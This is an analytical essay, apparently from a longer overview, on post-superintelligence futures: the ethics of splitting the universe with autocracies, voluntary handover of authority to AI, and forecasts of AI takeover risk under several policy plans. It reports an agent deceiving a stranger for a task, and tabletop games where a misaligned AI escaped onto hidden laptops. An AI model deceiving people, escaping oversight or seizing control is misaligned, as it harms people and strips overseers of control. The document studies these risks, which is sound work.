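The evidence on AI behaviour has become less favourable to Davidson's argument since he published it in January 2025. He called the models at the time "really nice and ethical", but warned that future models might be trained much more on automatically scored tasks, which reward success rather than kindness. The AISI incident of 2026, in which an agent tried to deceive a stranger because it would help with a task, fits that warning. His argument about the kind of person who would seize the world doesn't depend on how well AI behaves.

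### Whether autocracies should get a permanent share

A deal that split the universe evenly between the United States and China could let a dictator and their chosen successors rule half of it forever. Opponents point out that vast numbers of future people would live under a government they had no part in choosing. A more effective deal would leave outsiders less able to help them.

Supporters of an equal split can reply that a race could also end with an autocracy in charge, perhaps of everything. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning a race, but the race has a 50% chance of destroying everyone. On average, democracy then gets 40% of the universe, autocracy gets 10%, and nobody gets the rest. With an equal split that avoids the race, each gets 50%.

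The deal gives democracy a little more and autocracy a lot more. Whether that is an improvement depends mostly on whether life under a permanent dictatorship would be better than no life at all. A dictator might allow people to live well, or might use them to glorify the regime. The example also assumes that the United States would stay democratic after winning, which a coup could prevent.

The two sides could agree on rules for the whole universe, such as Plan A's bans on slavery and torture, and add a right to leave. A ruler who mainly wanted territory might accept such rules in exchange for a few more galaxies. But outsiders would need to check that the ruler followed the rules, and a dictator who feared losing control might refuse to let people leave.

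### Whether permanent inequality is acceptable if everyone is rich

In Plan A's epilogue, people could sell their equal claims to the universe, so a few might end up owning most of it. Even the poorest would still be far richer than almost anyone today, and supporters can add that the sales would be voluntary.

Critics answer that wealth doesn't end poverty if new needs appear. Hunger and plague kill few people in rich countries today, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or have nowhere to live. In a much richer future, poor people might die because they can't afford something that nobody has invented yet. A ban on selling claims to space would not be unusual, since laws already stop people from selling their organs or signing away their state pensions.

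People with more galaxies might live longer, but that alone doesn't settle the case for equality. If lifespan rose in proportion to resources, total years of life would be the same however people divided the galaxies, so someone who cares only about the total would have no reason to object to an unequal division. The objection would have to be that a poor person's next year matters more than a rich person's billionth, or that such a gap is unfair in itself.

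The critics have a stronger argument if wealth brings power. Rich owners could pay for laws that favoured them and gradually take what others had, so a comfortable minimum would last only as long as they allowed it. Equal shares could also be hard to maintain, because people might copy themselves to collect more unless the law counted all the copies as one person.

### Whether people should willingly hand authority to AI

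Some people would choose to give AI lasting control over society's direction, which is now often called handover. Unlike an AI takeover, handover would rely on AI with the goals that people intended it to have. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

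The main argument for handover starts from cases like driving. If AI drives more safely than people, more people will die if we insist on human drivers, and the same could be true if we insist on human control over preventing pandemics or wars. Mowshowitz gives a more reluctant argument in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He thinks every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

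Teslo asks when most of humanity would have consented to giving an AI control of the future, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. The comparison with cars is weak on the second point, because people can count crashes and take a bad model off the road, but they could give away control of the future only once.

On November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The article also cited a February interview in which Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Several people had publicly criticised handover before the article appeared.

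Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by the report and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The report had also included Amodei's view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

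The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. His remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits it less well, because it imagines AI systems distributing resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he presented this as one possible economy and did not recommend it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) also points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

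His rivals take a very similar position in public. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei using the same words about letting AI govern. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All these companies sell AI that automates decisions, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so each had commercial reasons to reassure people.

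Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of society. He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry think this is inevitable, not that they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Amodei's distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. A minister who uses AI to help with each decision, and always follows its advice, has largely stopped governing. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually in this way.

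Whether people can take authority back may therefore matter more. A commenter on Davidson's argument suggests an AI government with a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. That would be much easier to defend than a permanent handover, if people could still manage without the AI when the term ended.

### Which moral views favour which path

People who agreed on all the facts could still prefer different paths.

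| Moral view | Path it favours most | What it gives most reason to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reflection leads most minds to the same values | Extended deliberation | Any permanent choice made early |
| People will always disagree, but many of their goals can coexist | Negotiated settlement with room for moral trade | Seizure by a small group |
| Preventing terrible suffering matters far more than creating happiness | Negotiated settlement that bans threats and cruelty everywhere | Rule by a sadist, or competition in which anyone can make threats |
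| People have a right to govern themselves, even badly | Extended deliberation, or a settlement that voters approve | AI takeover, seizure and permanent handover |
| People alive today matter most | Negotiated settlement that quickly shares medicine and wealth | A deliberation lasting centuries |
| Nobody deserves enough trust to hold lasting power | Open competition, with limits on the most dangerous weapons | Any singleton, including one that enforces a long debate |

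People also disagree about whether a future run by AI could be good. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views. On a "humanity forever" view, a future without recognisably human values might be empty even if the AI systems running it had reflected carefully and harmed nobody. People who hope for a "worthy successor" could welcome rule by the right AI, even if its values were very different from ours. Both groups want to prevent a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

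These two groups might also be able to divide space by distance if the first cared only about what happened nearby. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because the others would give up little.

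## How likely each path is thought to be

Even the best available path is a poor goal if it has almost no chance of happening. Several people have published odds for the paths or for closely related events. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so they had no past cases to count, and nearly all the numbers are the personal judgements of one author or a few colleagues.

### A calculation from three guesses

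*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, gives a two-thirds chance that the leading national AI project will try to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a one-third chance that it will aim for a world where no country has one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, at one in four if the project tries to dominate and three in four if it tries to share power. The post argues that trying to dominate is more dangerous because a rush to superintelligence leaves little time for safety work, and because people might misuse the result.

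Multiplying these guesses gives three outcomes:

- One dominant power: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%.
- Several powers: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%.
- Existential catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58%.

About 50 of those 58 percentage points come from attempts to dominate, and the other 8 from attempts to share power. The next table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Guess that changes | One dominant power | Several powers | Catastrophe |
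|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Chance that the leader tries to dominate falls from 2/3 to 1/3 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Chance that an attempt to dominate avoids catastrophe rises from 1/4 to 1/2 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Chance that an attempt to share avoids catastrophe falls from 3/4 to 1/2 | 17% | 17% | 67% |

If the leader is less likely to try to dominate, the probability of catastrophe falls to 42%, and a world of several powers becomes six times as likely as one with a single dominant power. If attempts to dominate are safer instead, the probability of catastrophe is also 42%, but a single dominant power is more likely than several. So two people could agree on the risk of catastrophe and still disagree about who would hold power if it were avoided.

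The calculation also assumes that a project that tries to dominate either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. But in one of the post's stories, rivals discover a country's secret project and force it to join a multinational one. If half of the attempts that avoided catastrophe ended this way, the chance of one dominant power would fall from 17% to 8%, and the chance of several powers would rise from 25% to 33%.

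The three outcomes match the five paths only loosely. "Several powers" covers a joint project under a treaty, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other, and a winner that chooses to give its power away. The figure for catastrophe includes both human misuse and AI takeover, but in a reply to a commenter, the author treats the whole 58% as the chance that AI takes over.

### The odds behind Plan A

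The AI Futures Project's launch post for Plan A calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". 80,000 Hours' late July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives the authors' odds of Plan A or something like it happening as 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, and so is any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could. He guesses that the requirement to publish nearly all AI research is the least likely part of the plan.

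Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gives more detailed figures in a supplement, which *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes. Five of the six authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen. Lifland estimated the results of each plan if it began in early 2029.

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Risk of takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 28% | 42% |
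| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: American regulation without sabotage | 8–25% | 55% | 25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 10–20% | 60% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% | 10% |

All five consider Plan D, in which companies carry on racing, the most likely. Kokotajlo gives it 30%. Plans B and C are the other main alternatives to Plan A that involve no deal. In the group's short scenarios for B, C and D, China won't accept a deal because the US refuses to let it check US compliance. The odds of all three therefore depend partly on how likely diplomacy is to fail.

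Kokotajlo gives Plan D about a 30% chance and Greenblatt gives it 28%, so they have nearly the same view of the politics. But Kokotajlo thinks the chance of AI takeover under Plan D would be 90%, while Greenblatt thinks it would be only 45%. Plan D therefore adds about 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall estimate of takeover risk and about 13 to Greenblatt's. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to align AI in a hurry.

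Lifland's table also allows a rough overall estimate. Weighting each plan by the midpoint of its range gives about a 61% risk of AI takeover across the five plans and about a 20% chance of a great future. The other 19% covers worlds where people keep control but the future still isn't great. Some of those would be dictatorships, and others might only be disappointing. This estimate combines one person's view of the results with five people's odds, and it leaves out Plan S, a full shutdown, which Lifland doesn't score.

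The 61% is close to the forum post's 58%, but this is weak confirmation because the post illustrates its outcomes with both endings of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write.

Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments adopted Plan A, there would be a roughly 15% chance of a total catastrophe. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and approve it, probably in the early years, when they have little experience. The next most likely is a breakdown of the deal. For example, a war over Taiwan might end the inspections even if it had nothing to do with AI.

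### What about 100 games can show

Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 tabletop games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI can do AI research on its own. The players usually race, and by the end the AI systems could easily take over if they were misaligned.

But whoever plays the AI decides whether it is misaligned, so the share of games that end in takeover is weak evidence about the real risk. The games are better evidence about how people respond to pressure. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, and the players running the companies told them to go faster.

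About three or four games ended in much the same way. A misaligned AI had escaped and was hiding on scattered laptops. Frightened governments had jointly shut down most data centres, while the US, China or both kept a small secret project going. Nobody planned this combination of AI escape, negotiation and cheating, which suggests that the five paths are not mutually exclusive.

Around ten games began with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. They went much better on average, but not always well. In roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research public and learned little about alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and AI took over. In another game the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

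### Why forecasts rarely measure the same thing

People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI leads to disaster. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* warns that these figures aren't strictly comparable, because people define doom differently and assume different periods and conditions. Some count only extinction, while others might include a permanent dictatorship, so their number doesn't show whether they fear AI systems or the people who control them.

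"Plan A" refers to different plans in different sources. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A, rising to 75% under his Plan E. *AI 2040* (2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote, puts the risk under its own Plan A at 19–30%. Kokotajlo's 15% is below that range, perhaps because "total catastrophe" is a narrower event than takeover.

Estimates of the odds that Plan A happens also vary. They were 5–20% in the interview and 3–15% in the supplement. In its introduction to another interview, Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

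Some forecasts apply only if humanity avoids a catastrophe. The forum post puts the chance of an outcome with several powers at 25% overall, but at 60% if there is no catastrophe. Both numbers come from the same forecast, so someone who read only the higher one might think the forecast was optimistic.

A 2021 survey asked leading researchers on AI safety and governance how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They attributed about half of the possible catastrophes to three takeover scenarios. In one, a single AI system suddenly becomes superintelligent. In the other two, many systems gradually gain influence, either by pursuing crude measures of success or by learning to seek influence for its own sake. The answers show how the researchers thought a catastrophe would probably happen, but not how likely they thought one was. They also predate ChatGPT and the recent automation of AI research,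 so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, gives expert estimates of the probability of AI takeover that range from below 1% to 99%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. An average can hide most of the disagreement. For example, nine experts who said 5% and one who said 99% would produce the same median and mean. The compilation also links these estimates to p(doom), which is a broader idea than takeover.

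Survey averages also depend on who answers. Suppose 20 of 100 experts think the risk is 50% and the other 80 think it is 1%. If everyone answers, the average is about 11%. If all the worried experts answer but only 20 of the others do, it is about 26%. This sort of bias is likely because many people who reject the premise see little point in answering. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in one of the reactions to Plan A that thezvi collected, found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He thinks people have very different intuitions about whether superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and he doesn't think it would be.

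A story made of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole, as with Delaney's three claims about deterrence. But readers may find it more convincing than a bare statement of how it ends, because each step makes the next seem natural. The policy commentator Séb Krier criticised *AI 2040* on these grounds, arguing that the scenario format makes a story look more coherent than it is.

The AI Futures Project argues that writing a plan out in detail makes its authors less confident in it, because they discover steps they can't make plausible. Writing a scenario may help its authors find weak points and still make its readers overconfident. Even if one exact story is unlikely, its ending may not be, since many other stories could lead to the same outcome.

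### How far the forecasts agree

None of these forecasters gives odds for all five paths. The closest figures leave large gaps.

| Path | Closest estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 28% under Plan A to 75% under Plan D, from Lifland's figures in Hamamoto | Plan S and other responses that Lifland didn't score |
| Seizure by a small group | 17% for one dominant nation, from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Coups inside a country and seizures by a company |
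| Open competition | 25–50% for Plan D, from the same supplement as Lifland's figures | Who holds power when the race ends |
| Negotiated settlement | 3–15% or 5–20% for Plan A | Other agreements, such as a long shutdown |
| Extended deliberation | None | Everything |

These figures can't be added up, because one path can lead to another. For example, most of the AI takeovers that Lifland and Kokotajlo fear would result from open competition.

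Forecasters most consistently rank a race as more dangerous than a slowdown that rivals agree on. Lifland puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% in a race and 28% under Plan A. The forum post puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if the leader tries to dominate and 25% if it tries to share power. Greenblatt, who is much less worried than Kokotajlo, still puts the risk of takeover in a race well above the 19–30% that the group expects under Plan A. So people can accept this ranking without being very pessimistic about alignment, but they have to take superintelligence seriously, which Lee doesn't.

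The same people also think a race is more likely than the deal they would prefer. This ranking could change quickly because it depends on politics. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause had little chance. They became more hopeful after ChatGPT alarmed the public. Alexander thinks many are now too hopeful and are neglecting to prepare for a continued race.

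There is no similar agreement on whether AI systems or a small group of people are more likely to seize power. The two risks are also linked. Suppose that a small group seizes power in half of all futures in which people keep control of AI. If the risk of AI takeover is 75%, the chance of a seizure by a small group is 12.5%. If better alignment cuts the risk of AI takeover to 25%, that chance rises to 37.5%, even though nobody has become more willing to attempt a seizure. Someone who thinks a human dictatorship is unlikely may therefore think so because they expect AI to take over first.

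A good record on earlier predictions would make these estimates more credible. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* had also expected the leading companies to be three to nine months apart, but the gap was closer to zero to two months. The smaller gap is some evidence against a single winner, but these results test the group's forecasts of technology far more than its forecasts of war, treaties or coups.

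AI may soon supply more forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Most questions about the paths are conditional. If the US and China never sign a deal, nobody will find out whether a forecast of what would follow was right. Forecasters can still build a record by predicting earlier steps, such as whether either country will admit the other's inspectors to a data centre before 2029.
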